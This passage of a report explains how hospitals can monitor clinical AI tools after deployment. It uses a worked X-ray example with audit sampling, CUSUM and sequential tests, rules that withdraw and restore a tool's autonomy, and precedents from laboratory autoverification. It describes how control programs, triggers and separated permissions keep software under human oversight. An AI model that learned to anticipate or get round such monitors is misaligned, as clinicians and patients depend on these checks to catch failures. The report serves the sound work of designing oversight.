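The study classes 117 of those 138 cases as negative. It doesn't define "negative" there, but its accuracy figures fit only if the word refers to the product's answer, which would mean that all six programs missed these bleeds. On that reading, the test set contained 1,315 scans with a bleed. Releasing every scan that the product called negative would have released 40% of the bleeds. Releasing only those on which all six programs agreed would have cut this to 9%, which is still far too many for unattended use.

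The method is also weakest on negative answers in populations where few people are ill, which make up most of the cases that software releases. For a negative answer, the researchers warned the radiologist only if all five models disagreed with the product. They calculated that at a prevalence of 30%, these warnings would improve accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms, with false alarms in 1.1% of cases. At 15%, the gain would be 1.4%, with false alarms in 1.3% of cases. At 5%, the gain would be only 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases. Warnings about positive answers were worthwhile at all three levels.

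Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement by day, week or month and treat a marked change as a possible sign of drift, but they did not test this. If new equipment caused all six programs to make the same errors, agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. Each new use also requires its own training data, in this case up to 18,370 labelled scans. The policy brief adds that the monitor worked less well for some sex, age and racial groups. It recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to support performance monitoring as a condition of deployment.

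### Clinicians' reactions

When a radiologist rejects the software's answer, the hospital has evidence that the answer may be wrong. Language models can now extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, so a hospital can compare these diagnoses with the software's answers across many scans. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues) studied a commercial hemorrhage detector on 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American practices and assessed whether ChatGPT-4 Turbo could help automate the monitoring.

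An override rate depends on clinicians as well as software. It can fall because the software has improved or because staff have stopped checking it, and it can change with the rota because clinicians' accuracy varies during the day. There is no clinician response to count for a released film, because no radiologist has written a report on it.

Monitoring based on the hospital's records can therefore be badly misleading. After the change of detectors, clinicians confirm 960 findings a month, all on films that the tool kept for them. A hospital that calculates sensitivity from its records divides 960 by 960 and gets 100%. The 40 released findings appear in the records as normal films, and the result would still be 100% if the tool had released 400.

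### Auditing the released cases

The hospital discovers some errors only when a patient returns, which may be late and must be to the same hospital. To estimate the error rate among released films, it needs a random audit sample. Films that scored just below the threshold or look unusual are also worth checking because they probably contain more errors, but the hospital can't use this selected sample to estimate how many errors remain among the other films. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the results of random and high-risk samples separate.

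They also recommend hiding the software's decisions from auditors. In a mammography study they cite, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. An auditor who receives a folder labelled "released as normal" sees the software's suggestion for every film in it. The X-ray hospital could instead mix its audit films into the 6,000 that clinicians already read. Adding 200 films would lengthen that list by about 3%.

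A month's audit of 200 films, or 5% of those released, provides little information by itself. After the change of detectors, 1% of released films show a finding, so the auditors find two on average and none in 13% of months. If they find exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for the released-group event rate runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, or about 5 to 140 missed findings among the 4,000 released films.

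### Comparing one month with another

A *two-sample test* calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed between two groups of cases. The comparison is simple here because the hospital already has a good estimate of the earlier rate, 0.25%. If that rate still held, a monthly audit of 200 films would turn up three or more missed findings in only 1.4% of months. The hospital could therefore raise an alarm whenever an audit finds three or more.

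This rule would give a false alarm about once every six years on average. Once the rate had risen to 1%, the rule would have a 32% chance of raising the alarm each month, so it would take about three months on average to detect the rise.

The rule's main weakness is that it starts again every month. If auditors found two missed findings in each of three successive months, the rule would never respond, although six in 600 audits would happen in only about one in 220 three-month periods if nothing had changed. But adding up results over a longer period before testing them can delay detection, as Steiner and Woodall (2016) warn in *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons.

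Testing more often also raises the risk of a false alarm. A hospital that runs an ordinary test at the usual 5% level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the tool's performance never changes. Testing the accumulated data after every film at the same 5% level would also push the false-alarm rate far above 5%.

### Following the evidence case by case

Sequential tests avoid these problems by updating a running sum after each audited film. The hospital chooses an acceptable rate, here 0.25%, and a rate it wants to detect, here 1%. A missed finding is four times as likely under the higher rate, and a clean audit is slightly less likely. The amounts added to the sum are the logarithms of these ratios:

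missed finding: ln(0.01 / 0.0025) = ln 4 = 1.386

clean audit: ln(0.99 / 0.9975) = −0.0075

In the *sequential probability-ratio test*, the sum starts at zero, and the test stops when it reaches an upper or a lower limit. The hospital concludes that the rate has risen to 1% if the sum reaches the upper limit, or that it is still 0.25% if the sum reaches the lower one. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk of either mistake, the limits are about +2.94 and −2.94. Reaching the lower limit takes about 390 clean audits in a row, so at 200 audits a month, it takes almost two months to clear even a flawless tool.

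This test suits a single question, such as whether the tool still works after a change of detectors. It is less suitable for permanent monitoring, because the sum falls by about 0.8 a month while the tool performs well. If the hospital ignored the lower limit and kept counting, the sum would be near −10 after a good year. If the detectors then changed, it would take the sum more than seven months just to climb back to zero.

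The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero. If Sₜ is the sum after audit t and Wₜ is the amount for that audit, then:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

The hospital raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a chosen level, h. According to *Improving Outcomes Defending Patient Safety*, Page proposed the method in 1954 to detect small shifts in production processes. Hospitals later adopted it to monitor surgeons. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same formula for surgical outcomes and describes two measures of a chart's quality: the average number of cases before a false alarm, which should be large, and the average number before a true alarm, which should be small. Raising h increases both averages.

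For the X-ray hospital, with 200 audits a month and a sum that starts at zero, the averages are approximately:

| Alarm level h | Time between false alarms | Delay after the rate rises to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 months | 1.2 months |
| 4 | 8 years | 2.8 months |
| 6 | 60 years | 4.3 months |

Each step down the table adds about a month and a half to the delay but makes false alarms seven to ten times rarer. At level 4, the chart is slightly faster than the rule of three missed findings in a month and gives fewer false alarms. Its advantage would be bigger for a smaller, lasting change that rarely produced three missed findings in a month.

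*KAISEN* (2026) tested the same trade-off on risk models for 16 diseases. The researchers introduced an artificial change halfway through each of 48 runs. At the lowest and most sensitive alarm level, the chart detected the change in 41 runs but also gave 59 false alarms. Doubling the level reduced the false alarms to 11 and the detections to 38, and raised the median delay from zero to two monitoring periods.

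A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough, because it keeps restarting. *Anytime-valid tests* limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the hospital checks the results. One can think of such a test as a bet against the claim that the rate is still 0.25%. The hospital starts with one imaginary pound. Its stake quadruples with each missed finding and shrinks by about 0.75% with each clean audit. If the claim is true, these gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 pounds is at most 5%.

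The logarithm of the stake equals the sum in the sequential probability-ratio test, so this version has the same disadvantage after a long period of good performance. Dolin and colleagues discuss a related family of anytime-valid methods, which test whether new cases are still exchangeable with old ones. They consider that assumption fragile in hospitals, where cases from the same site or period tend to resemble one another. They also object that these methods don't identify which kind of drift has occurred or which patients it affects. They prefer two-sample tests but recommend anytime-valid corrections for a hospital that runs many monitors at once, such as one per patient group.

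### How long the X-ray hospital would wait

Suppose the hospital audits 5% of its released films and sets the alarm level at 4. After the change of detectors, an average month contributes:

2 missed findings × 1.386 = +2.77

198 clean audits × −0.0075 = −1.49

The sum therefore rises by about 1.3 a month and takes about three months to reach 4. In that time, the tool releases about 120 findings, compared with 30 if the detectors had not changed. The audit finds about six of the 120.

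If the hospital audits 25% of the released films, or 1,000 a month, the sum rises by about 6.4 a month. The alarm comes in under three weeks, after about 25 missed findings. But the audit uses up a quarter of the 4,000 readings that the tool saves each month. False alarms also become more frequent, because the hospital audits five times as many films a month. At level 4, it can expect one every 20 months instead of every eight years. Raising the level to 6 would lengthen the interval to about 12 years, and the alarm after the change of detectors would still come within four weeks.

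The earlier weighting, which treats one missed finding as equivalent to 200 readings, allows the two audits to be compared. Each month with the new detectors, the tool causes extra harm equivalent to 7,200 readings and saves 4,000, a net loss of 3,200. The larger audit raises the alarm about two and a half months earlier, which avoids a net loss of about 8,000 readings if the hospital then suspends the tool. It requires 800 extra readings every month, so it is worthwhile only if a change like the new detectors happens more often than about once every ten months. A hospital that expects fewer such changes could audit heavily for a few weeks after each known change to its equipment or software, and lightly the rest of the time.

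These delays assume that auditors recognize every missed finding. If they overlook half of them, they see a rate of 0.5% after the change instead of 1%. With the same weights, the sum no longer trends upward, and the alarm depends on a chance run of missed findings. The hospital can correct for this by having the same auditors measure the normal rate, which they would see as 0.125% instead of 0.25%. It can then set the weights to detect a rise to 0.5%, but the alarm would still take about twice as long.

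Smaller changes are also hard to detect. If the true rate doubled from 0.25% to 0.5%, a chart designed to detect 1% would again show no upward trend, even though the tool would release ten extra findings every month. The hospital could choose weights to detect a smaller increase, but it would need more audits to tell the two rates apart.

A change in the patient mix can also set off the chart's alarm. In the winter example from the previous section, the event rate in the released group rose to about 0.4% because more patients were ill, while the tool still released 1% of findings. Surgeons face the same problem when they begin to operate on sicker patients. Risk-adjusted charts replace the fixed acceptable rate with one calculated from each patient's characteristics. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* warns that the patient mix can still strongly affect their false-alarm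 rate. The usual advice is to recalculate the alarm level when the mix changes.

### Charting disagreement with an AI judge

Software that writes clinical notes produces too much text for clinicians to check. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. Hospitals and vendors have therefore begun to use *AI judges*, models that grade another system's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians audit a random sample of the judge's verdicts and that the hospital use a CUSUM or a sequential probability-ratio test to monitor how often the clinicians disagree with the judge.

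A disagreement here corresponds to a missed finding in the X-ray example, but the cause of a rise in disagreements would be less clear. The judge may have changed, perhaps because its vendor updated the underlying model, or the note-writing software or the patients may have changed. To check whether the judge has changed, the hospital can have it regrade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled and see whether its verdicts differ from before. Clinicians also have to review new notes, because a fixed set can't show how well the judge grades notes about current patients.

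A judge can also be useless despite a low rate of disagreement with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example in which a judge disagrees with clinicians on ten of 100 notes, passing five unsafe notes and failing five safe ones. If 50 of the 100 notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 90% of them. If only five are unsafe, it has caught none, yet the disagreement rate is still 10%. A chart of missed unsafe notes would be more useful to a hospital than a chart of all disagreements, but missed unsafe notes would accumulate more slowly.

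Omissions need particular attention because AI judges may miss them. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight designs of AI judge did little better than chance at telling complete notes from copies with a fact removed. If a note leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care when chest pain returns, the judge may pass it, and only a clinician who compares the note with the consultation will notice. The proposal to chart disagreement is untested. Abou Mrad and colleagues say that their evidence requirements still need tests of feasibility and benefit. One of them co-founded a company that develops infrastructure for clinical AI autonomy.

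### When treatment and records distort the count

Successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose a sepsis tool warns about 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment. Doctors respond, and treatment prevents 20 of those 40 cases. The records show that only 20 of the 100 patients deteriorated, so the tool's positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 40%. Recalibrating the tool to fit these records will lower the scores of the patients whom the warnings helped most.

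Effective treatment raises the recorded event-release rate too. Suppose five patients whom the tool released also deteriorated. Without treatment there would have been 45 events, and the tool would have released 11% of them. Because treatment prevented 20 events, the records contain only 25, and the recorded rate is 20%. A hospital with a limit of 15% would wrongly conclude that the tool had failed.

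This distortion mostly doesn't affect the event rate in the released group, because clinicians get no warning that would prompt them to treat those patients. It also doesn't affect audits of chest X-rays, since pneumonia stays visible on a film taken before treatment. The hospital has no equally good check for predictions about the future. It could run the software in shadow mode for a random share of patients and compare the warnings with their outcomes, but those patients would lose the benefit of the warnings.

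In real data, several such effects occur together. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a sepsis model can simultaneously change patients' physiology, the tests doctors order, and the relationship between measurements and diagnosis. They describe working out how much each cause contributes to a loss of performance as an unsolved problem.

The software can also influence the records that the hospital uses to judge it. When the X-ray tool wrongly releases a film as "normal", that result enters the patient's file, and a doctor may copy it into a discharge letter. If a language model later extracts diagnoses from such letters to check the tool, the missed finding will be counted as a correct answer. If radiologists see the tool's score before they read a film, their reports may move towards it, and the rate of disagreement will fall even if the tool has not improved.

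Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, describes a longer loop in which predictions enter coded health records and later models learn from those records. His argument is theoretical and he reports no empirical validation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. As a simple precaution, a hospital can mark every report and diagnosis code that software produced or suggested, and leave them out when it calculates how often the software is right.

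## Writing the rule that withdraws and restores autonomy

When the chart at the X-ray hospital reaches its alarm level, something has to stop the tool. Liu and Liu point out in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026) that an alert alone may not change what software is permitted to do. They propose that crossing a preset limit should automatically narrow the software's permission until a human has reconsidered it. Their article is about software that manages a patient over weeks, for example by scheduling blood tests for someone taking warfarin, but an X-ray tool also needs an alarm that automatically limits what it may do.

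### An example of a complete rule

The rule below is an invented example, not a recommended protocol. It uses the CUSUM chart from the previous section with two alarm levels instead of one.

| | Normal | Restricted | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films released | Scores below 1%, about 4,000 a month | Scores below 0.3%, about 2,500 a month | None |
| Films audited | 5% of those scoring below 1% (200 a month) | 25% of those scoring below 1% (1,000 a month) | Clinicians read every film |
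| Trigger | The sum has fallen back to zero; after a suspension, also a month in the restricted state | The sum reaches 2, or the tool passes the return test after a suspension | The sum reaches 4, or a listed event occurs |
| Who acts | The safety officer signs | A control program restricts the tool; after a suspension, a committee signs | The control program, or any radiologist on duty |
| How fast | Next working day | Within an hour of the audit result | Within minutes |
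| What clinicians see | Released reports state that no clinician has read the film | The same, plus a notice giving the reason and start time | A notice, and no scores or flags from the tool |

In the restricted state, the audit still covers films that score between 0.3% and 1%, so its results remain comparable and the chart can continue with the same weights. Clinicians already read all 1,500 of these films, so the larger audit adds only 625 readings to the 7,500 films that now go to clinicians each month.

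After the change of detectors, the sum takes 1.2 months on average to reach 2. The larger audit then brings it to 4 in about ten days. With a single alarm level at 4 and a constant 5% audit, the hospital would wait 2.8 months before restricting the tool. The tool releases about 48 findings before the restriction, compared with about 112 under the single-level rule.

The stricter threshold helps here because the faint collapsed lungs now score 0.5%, so the tool sends them to clinicians again. If the new detectors had lowered these scores to 0.2%, the tool would have kept releasing them, and only the larger audit would have helped. A restricted state helps the hospital learn much sooner whether a tool is faulty, but it can't be relied on to make a faulty tool safe.

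The rule would sometimes restrict a healthy tool unnecessarily. Such a tool would reach level 2 about once every ten months and usually return to normal after about two weeks. Roughly one in eight of these episodes would lead to a suspension, so the hospital could expect a mistaken suspension about once every seven years.

The two levels resemble the soft and hard limits recommended in the University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, which offers guidance on transferring control from healthcare AI to staff. The software may cross a soft limit, which signals that a handover is approaching, but must never cross a hard limit. The guidance also calls for a *transfer state*, which is what the software does during the handover. At the X-ray hospital, the control program could hold every report the tool has prepared but not yet sent, and put those films on the clinicians' list.

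The control program should be separate from the X-ray tool. Liu and Liu want the supervised software to have no access to its own permissions, limits or completion criteria. They also insist that sending a notification does not complete a handover, because someone has to accept responsibility. For example, if no radiologist accepts the returned films within half an hour, the control program should call a deputy and keep release switched off.

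Different people are suited to different decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects or stops individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for problems across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. A radiologist who sees something alarming at night has enough information to stop the tool. Deciding whether it is safe to restart requires the audit results and the vendor's explanation, so the example leaves that decision to a committee.

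### Triggers that need no statistics

Some events justify action before anyone has counted an error.

| Event | Immediate action | Condition for resuming release |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the software | Suspend release before the update goes live | The new version passes the return test |
| The hospital replaces a detector in one room | Send that room's films to clinicians | The tool passes the return test on that room's films |
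| A data feed stops, such as patients' ages or locations | Send the affected films to clinicians | The feed works again, and staff have checked the films from the gap |
| The tool releases a film and the patient dies or needs emergency surgery because of the missed finding | Suspend release for up to 48 hours | Two radiologists find no sign of a wider fault |

An update or a new detector makes earlier evidence less relevant, even if the tool has improved. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) agree in *ClinGuard*, which proposes a supervisory program for AI assistants that arrange referrals and nursing-home places. The program compares the assistants' current behaviour with a baseline recorded in shadow mode, and the hospital must record a new baseline whenever the model, policies or workflow changes.

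A missing data feed is a different kind of problem, because the tool may work well once the data return. The hospital needs to decide in advance what happens until then. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes a study called Oralytics, in which software chose between interventions for participants. If the software could not retrieve the data it needed, a fallback picked one of the available options at random. That is reasonable when every option is harmless, but for X-rays the fallback has to be a clinician.

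The rule needs a careful definition of a serious miss. A tool that is working normally misses ten findings a month, so a rule that suspended it after any miss would keep it suspended almost permanently. Suppose one miss in 100 leads to a death or emergency surgery. A rule triggered only by those misses would suspend the tool about once every ten months even if its performance had not changed, which is tolerable for a 48-hour pause but not for a suspension of several weeks. During the pause, the radiologists can check whether similar films share the same problem, such as a new type of chest drain that the tool misreads.

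Breaches of the rule itself are easier to handle because the acceptable rate is zero. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for writing such limits in a form that software can read, gives the example of a triage assistant. A single diagnosis or prescription issued by the assistant alone, or a single triage without vital signs, triggers a plan for reversing the deployment. The equivalent for the X-ray tool would be releasing a film that scored above the threshold.

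### Why the hospital fixes the limits in advance

By the time an alarm sounds, the department may already depend on the tool. The managers who decide whether to suspend it will know that suspension means overtime and longer waits. They will also have a list of films with missed findings, and someone can argue that the finding on almost any of them was too faint to count.

A few such arguments make a large difference. If the true miss rate among released films is 1% but the hospital excuses one miss in three, the sum on the CUSUM chart rises at only about a quarter of the speed it should. The rule therefore has to define a miss, name the person who settles disputes, and set a deadline for audit readings, since an audit film that waits three weeks for a radiologist delays the alarm by three weeks.

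Choosing a limit after seeing the data also invalidates the calculations behind it. The estimate of one mistaken suspension in seven years holds only if the hospital set the levels at 2 and 4 beforehand. If managers raise the upper level to 6 whenever the sum approaches 4, nobody can say how long the rule would take to detect a fault.

*Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on automated operations in general, recommends setting thresholds by explicitly weighing missed faults, false alarms, delays and reviewers' workload against one another. A hospital with few spare radiologists may accept a slower alarm. It can also revise the thresholds at a scheduled review, as long as no alarm is in progress.

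ClinGuard lets hospitals adjust confidence thresholds and monitoring periods within a declared range, but a safety board must approve each change. Hospitals cannot remove the requirement that unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval. When staff override too many of ClinGuard's warnings, they may loosen a threshold, but only in shadow mode until clinicians have reviewed the results.

### Why restoring autonomy should be harder

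The consequences of a wrong decision explain only part of the difference between the rules for withdrawing and restoring autonomy. If one missed finding again counts as 200 readings, a tool that works properly brings a net benefit of 2,200 readings a month, and one affected by the new detectors causes a net loss of 3,200. Leaving the tool on is therefore worthwhile unless the chance that it is faulty exceeds 2,200 / (2,200 + 3,200), or 41%.

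The tool is more likely to be faulty after a suspension than on an ordinary day. Suppose a fault like the new detectors occurs once every two years and lasts about six weeks before the rule stops the tool. On an ordinary day, the chance that the tool is faulty is about 6%. In 14 years, the hospital would see seven justified suspensions and two mistaken ones, so after any suspension the chance is 78%. The hospital then needs stronger evidence than a few good days to bring the chance back below 41%.

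Waiting is also safer than it was before the suspension, because clinicians read every film while the tool can continue in shadow mode and produce evidence without putting patients at risk. The York guidance calls a similar arrangement "hot standby". If the hospital let the tool resume as soon as the sum fell below 4, a borderline tool might stop and restart several times in a month, and staff would struggle to remember who was responsible for which films.

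Liu and Liu write that an improved indicator alone should not restore permission. They require an explicit human decision, with a defined scope and duration, and evidence that the original conditions hold again. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) likewise argues that software's authority should expand only as evidence accumulates, not automatically because a model performs well.

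### The return test

During a suspension, clinicians read every film, including the 4,000 a month that the tool would have released. The hospital can therefore count the tool's misses instead of estimating them from a small audit.

A simple test might require 600 such films without a miss. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass about 5% of the time (0.995^600), so passing puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate near 0.5%. But a healthy tool with a miss rate of 0.25% would pass only 22% of the time (0.9975^600), so the hospital would reject it nearly four times out of five.

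To give a healthy tool a reasonable chance of passing, the test has to include more films and allow some misses. In each row of the table, a tool with a true rate of 0.5% has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

| Films checked | Time in shadow mode | Misses allowed | Chance that a healthy tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4 to 5 days | 0 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 2 weeks | 4 | 44% |
| 4,000 | 1 month | 12 | 79% |
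| 6,000 | 6 weeks | 20 | 92% |
| 8,000 | 2 months | 29 | 98% |

A healthy tool makes ten misses in 4,000 films, and the tool with the new detectors would make 40, so allowing 12 is not lenient. A hospital that only wanted to rule out a miss rate of 1% could check 1,000 films, which takes about a week, and allow four misses. A healthy tool would pass that test 89% of the time. The 4,000-film test is stricter than the alarm, which was designed to detect a 1% miss rate, because the hospital now has particular reason to doubt the tool.

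If the vendor repairs the software, the hospital can rerun the new version on films from the whole suspension, as long as the vendor didn't use them for the repair. The films that caused the suspension belong in a separate check, because the repair has failed if the new version still releases them. ClinGuard requires a similar check before a new rule can block an action. The rule must catch a set of cases it is meant to catch, let through a set of legitimate ones, and abstain on a set it can't resolve.

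Repeated attempts make the test easier to pass. A tool with a rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of passing the 4,000-film version once, but an 18% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The hospital should require new films and a documented repair, or at least an explanation, before each further attempt.

Tired readers weaken the test more, because the clinicians who provide the reference answers also have thousands of extra films to read. If they overlook half of the findings among the films the tool would have released, a tool with a true miss rate of 0.5% will appear to make ten misses in 4,000 and will pass 79% of the time. A second radiologist should reread a random sample of these films so the hospital can estimate how many findings the first readers missed.

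Wu and colleagues give a few hundred cases per workflow and hospital unit as a working minimum for calibrating a threshold in shadow mode, but say they have not validated this as a general sample size. That would be too few for the X-ray tool. If the tool missed nothing in 300 films, the hospital could rule out a miss rate of 1% but not 0.5%, and a healthy tool would still fail this no-miss test more than half the time.

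### Who reads the films during a suspension

A full suspension gives clinicians two-thirds more films to read, or 61% more counting the 200 audit films they already read in the normal state. If the films the tool would have released take half as long to read as the others, reading time rises by only about one-third.

Suppose overtime and outside help let the staff read 8,500 films a month. During a suspension, 1,500 more films arrive each month than they can read, so 2,250 are waiting after six weeks. If the tool then moves to the restricted state, which requires 8,125 readings a month, the backlog shrinks by only 375 in the first month. Once the tool returns to normal, the staff can clear the rest in less than four weeks. If they could read only 7,500 films a month, the backlog would keep growing even in the restricted state.

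A hospital can maintain that reserve by using the time that the tool saves for work that can wait, such as teaching, research or a second reading of old films, and calling those radiologists back during a suspension. This is cheaper than keeping radiologists idle, but it is not possible if the hospital uses the tool to cut posts. The hospital can also arrange help from another hospital, although a neighbour that uses the same software may suspend it in the same week.

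*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that when AI stops, hospitals should owe patients a defined minimum service, such as enough capacity for triage, rather than the full normal service. It finds no such duty in existing continuity law or AI regulation. The X-ray hospital might promise to read emergency films within an hour and all others within two weeks, then work out how many radiologists that requires.

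Staff can rehearse the handover, as the University of York guidance recommends. If the X-ray hospital suspended release for one day every quarter, clinicians would read about 130 extra films that day. The rehearsal would test the notices, telephone numbers and rotas, and would also audit every film the tool would have released.

If a department can't cope with a full suspension, it may be able to suspend only part of the tool's work. Suppose one of four equally busy X-ray rooms receives a new detector. Sending only that room's films to clinicians adds 1,000 readings a month, an increase of 17%. But the return test then collects only 1,000 suitable films a month, so the 4,000-film version takes four months. Partial suspension also requires knowing which films are affected, so if the chart raises an alarm and nobody knows why, the hospital has no basis for exempting any room.

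When supervision demands more staff than a hospital has, Liu and Liu recommend giving the software less to do or adding supervisors, rather than silencing the triggers. This advice has limits for the X-ray hospital, because giving the tool less to do immediately leaves staff with more films to read. It works best before deployment, when the hospital can still decide to release 2,000 films a month instead of 4,000.

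The order in which clinicians read the backlog matters as much as its length. A safe order uses information from outside the tool: emergency and inpatient films first, then outpatients whose referral mentions a worrying symptom, then the rest by waiting time. Sorting from the tool's highest score to its lowest would be less safe. In the running example, it would put the faint collapsed lungs near the end of the list, because the tool was suspended for scoring them too low. Scores would be useful only if an investigation had shown that the tool still ranked films correctly, as Google's software did in London.

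Films released before the alarm also need attention. The tool released about 4,800 films in the 1.2 months before the restriction, too many to reread at once. The misses that auditors have already found can narrow the search. In this example, those misses would mostly have scores between 0.3% and 1%, and about 1,800 of the 4,800 films are in that range. Rereading those 1,800 would recover about 44 of the 48 missed findings, if the readers recognized all 44.

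### Published designs and what their authors have tested

Together, published designs contain most of the parts of such a rule, but no single design includes them all, and very little has been tested under clinical conditions.

| Design | Controls | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Liu's autonomy scale | Withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when its supporting conditions fail | Illustrative examples only |
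| Liu and Liu's article on recoverability | Four permission states, automatic narrowing, restoration by explicit human decision | None |
| Antibiotic prescribing support | Five defined reasons for giving no recommendation | A method using synthetic cases, without patient outcomes |
| ClinGuard | Three levels of autonomy, automatic downgrading, thresholds that depend on risk | Laboratory tests of speed and of inserted faults |
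| University of York guidance | Soft and hard limits, a safe state, criteria for resuming, rehearsals | The guidance reports none |

The autonomy scale builds on an *automation scope of practice*, a written statement of which tasks software may perform and under what conditions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a version with four tiers, the lowest of which covers decisions that physicians may not delegate. Liu and Liu add a safety case, which ties each permission to evidence from the hospital where the software runs. Their article on recoverability gives more detail on when permission should end. It defines four states, which are delegated execution, restricted execution, recommendation only and human control. A critical event can move the software directly to human control.

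*A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) describes software that either recommends a class of antibiotic or explicitly abstains. It abstains if information is missing, a risk is unknown, signals conflict, the case meets an exclusion rule or the situation remains ambiguous. The same inputs always produce the same output, so drift can't alter how the rules respond to a given patient. But the rules can become outdated, for example if local bacteria grow resistant, and the design has no rule for withdrawing the software's authority after a series of bad recommendations.

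Recording the reason for each abstention would also help a hospital that uses X-ray software, because the number of deferred films alone doesn't show why the software deferred them. A sudden rise in "missing information" points to a broken feed, whereas a rise in "ambiguous" suggests that the films or patients have changed.

ClinGuard comes closest to the three-state rule. Its AI assistant works in shadow mode at level 0, needs human approval for each action at level 1, and may act alone at level 2. A separate program lowers the level if it detects near misses, delays, unequal treatment of patient groups or a suspicious pattern of approvals, and it uses a CUSUM to find lasting changes. The default confidence threshold for doubtful inferences from clinical text is 0.9. Irreversible or urgent actions are expected to have a threshold of 0.95 or more, and administrative drafts a lower one. The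 design reserves level 2 for low-risk administrative tasks, so it would not let software release X-rays.

Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard by inserting five kinds of fault, such as an invented policy or an outdated patient record, into an assistant's proposals. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 altered proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on hospital records. Most of the misses involved missing documents. The unaltered proposals lacked the same documents, so the check flagged both versions, and the researchers could not count flagging the altered one as a catch.

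These were faults in single proposals, so the test did not cover a gradual loss of accuracy. In a separate test of 674 transactions, ClinGuard approved none, partly because the records lacked required forms, so we can't tell from the results how often it would approve a sound proposal. Its emergency switch worked in 0.13 milliseconds, but a hospital needs weeks to collect the evidence for using it. Duke University has applied for a patent on the methods, listing three of the researchers as inventors.

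No published trial appears to have tested a complete monitored rule, in which software releases cases, loses that authority through monitoring and regains it by passing a return test. Wu and colleagues plan a randomized trial at Duke University's hospitals, in which a board will oversee preset triggers for downgrading the system. Hospital units will start in shadow mode and move to level 1, where a human must approve every action that leaves the system. The trial will therefore not show what happens when a hospital withdraws authority from software that has been acting alone.

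## Precedents in laboratories, sepsis alerts and prescription renewals

Hospital laboratories have used a simple kind of monitored rule, called *autoverification*, for decades. Software sends a blood-test result to the patient's record without a laboratory technologist looking at it first. The doctor who ordered the test still reads the result and decides what to do, whereas the X-ray tool removes the last human check.

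### Blood tests that software releases

The case rule in a laboratory consists mostly of fixed limits. Suppose an analyser measures a patient's potassium at 7.5 mmol/L, far above the normal range of roughly 3.5 to 5. The software checks whether the value is within the analyser's reliable range and whether it is extreme enough to need a technologist. It also checks the analyser's error flags and an index of sample damage, because red cells that burst in the tube leak potassium. A *delta check* then compares the result with the patient's last one. If yesterday's potassium was 4.0, the patient's kidneys may be failing, but the sample may also be damaged or belong to someone else. The software holds the result for a technologist to investigate.

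Laboratory autoverification software releases most results without manual review. In *Autoverification in a Core Clinical Chemistry Laboratory at an Academic Medical Center* (2014), Krasowski and colleagues reported that software at the University of Iowa released 99.5% of chemistry results. Rates are lower elsewhere, such as the roughly 79% that Wang and colleagues reported in 2019 for clotting tests at a Chinese hospital. These figures measure how much work the software saves, not how safe it is. Laboratories usually validate their rules by comparing the software's decisions with those of technologists on the same results, so an error that both miss counts as agreement.

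The system rule depends on *control samples*, manufactured samples whose correct value the laboratory knows. Technologists run them through the analyser alongside patients' blood. In 1981, the clinical chemist James Westgard and his colleagues published *A Multi-Rule Shewhart Chart for Quality Control in Clinical Chemistry*, which combines several tests of whether the control results are too far from their expected values. Distances are given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the normal scatter of repeated measurements.

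| Rule | Pattern in the controls | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One control more than 2 SD from its known value | Warning: check the other rules |
| 1-3s | One control more than 3 SD away | Reject the run |
| 2-2s | Two in a row more than 2 SD away on the same side | Reject: the analyser has probably shifted |
| R-4s | One more than 2 SD high and another more than 2 SD low | Reject: the scatter has probably increased |
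| 4-1s | Four in a row more than 1 SD away on the same side | Reject: a smaller shift |
| 10-x | Ten in a row on the same side of the known value | Reject: a small, lasting shift |

The combination catches more real shifts than a 3 SD limit alone, without the frequent false alarms of a 2 SD limit. If a laboratory runs two controls at a time and stops whenever either is more than 2 SD from its expected value, it will stop on 9% of runs even when the analyser is working properly. A 3 SD limit reduces this to 0.5%, but the laboratory will miss more real shifts. If a worn part raises every result by 2 SD, the 3 SD limit alone has a 29% chance of catching the shift at the next run, and adding the 2-2s rule raises the chance to 41%. For a shift of 3 SD, the two rules together have an 87% chance.

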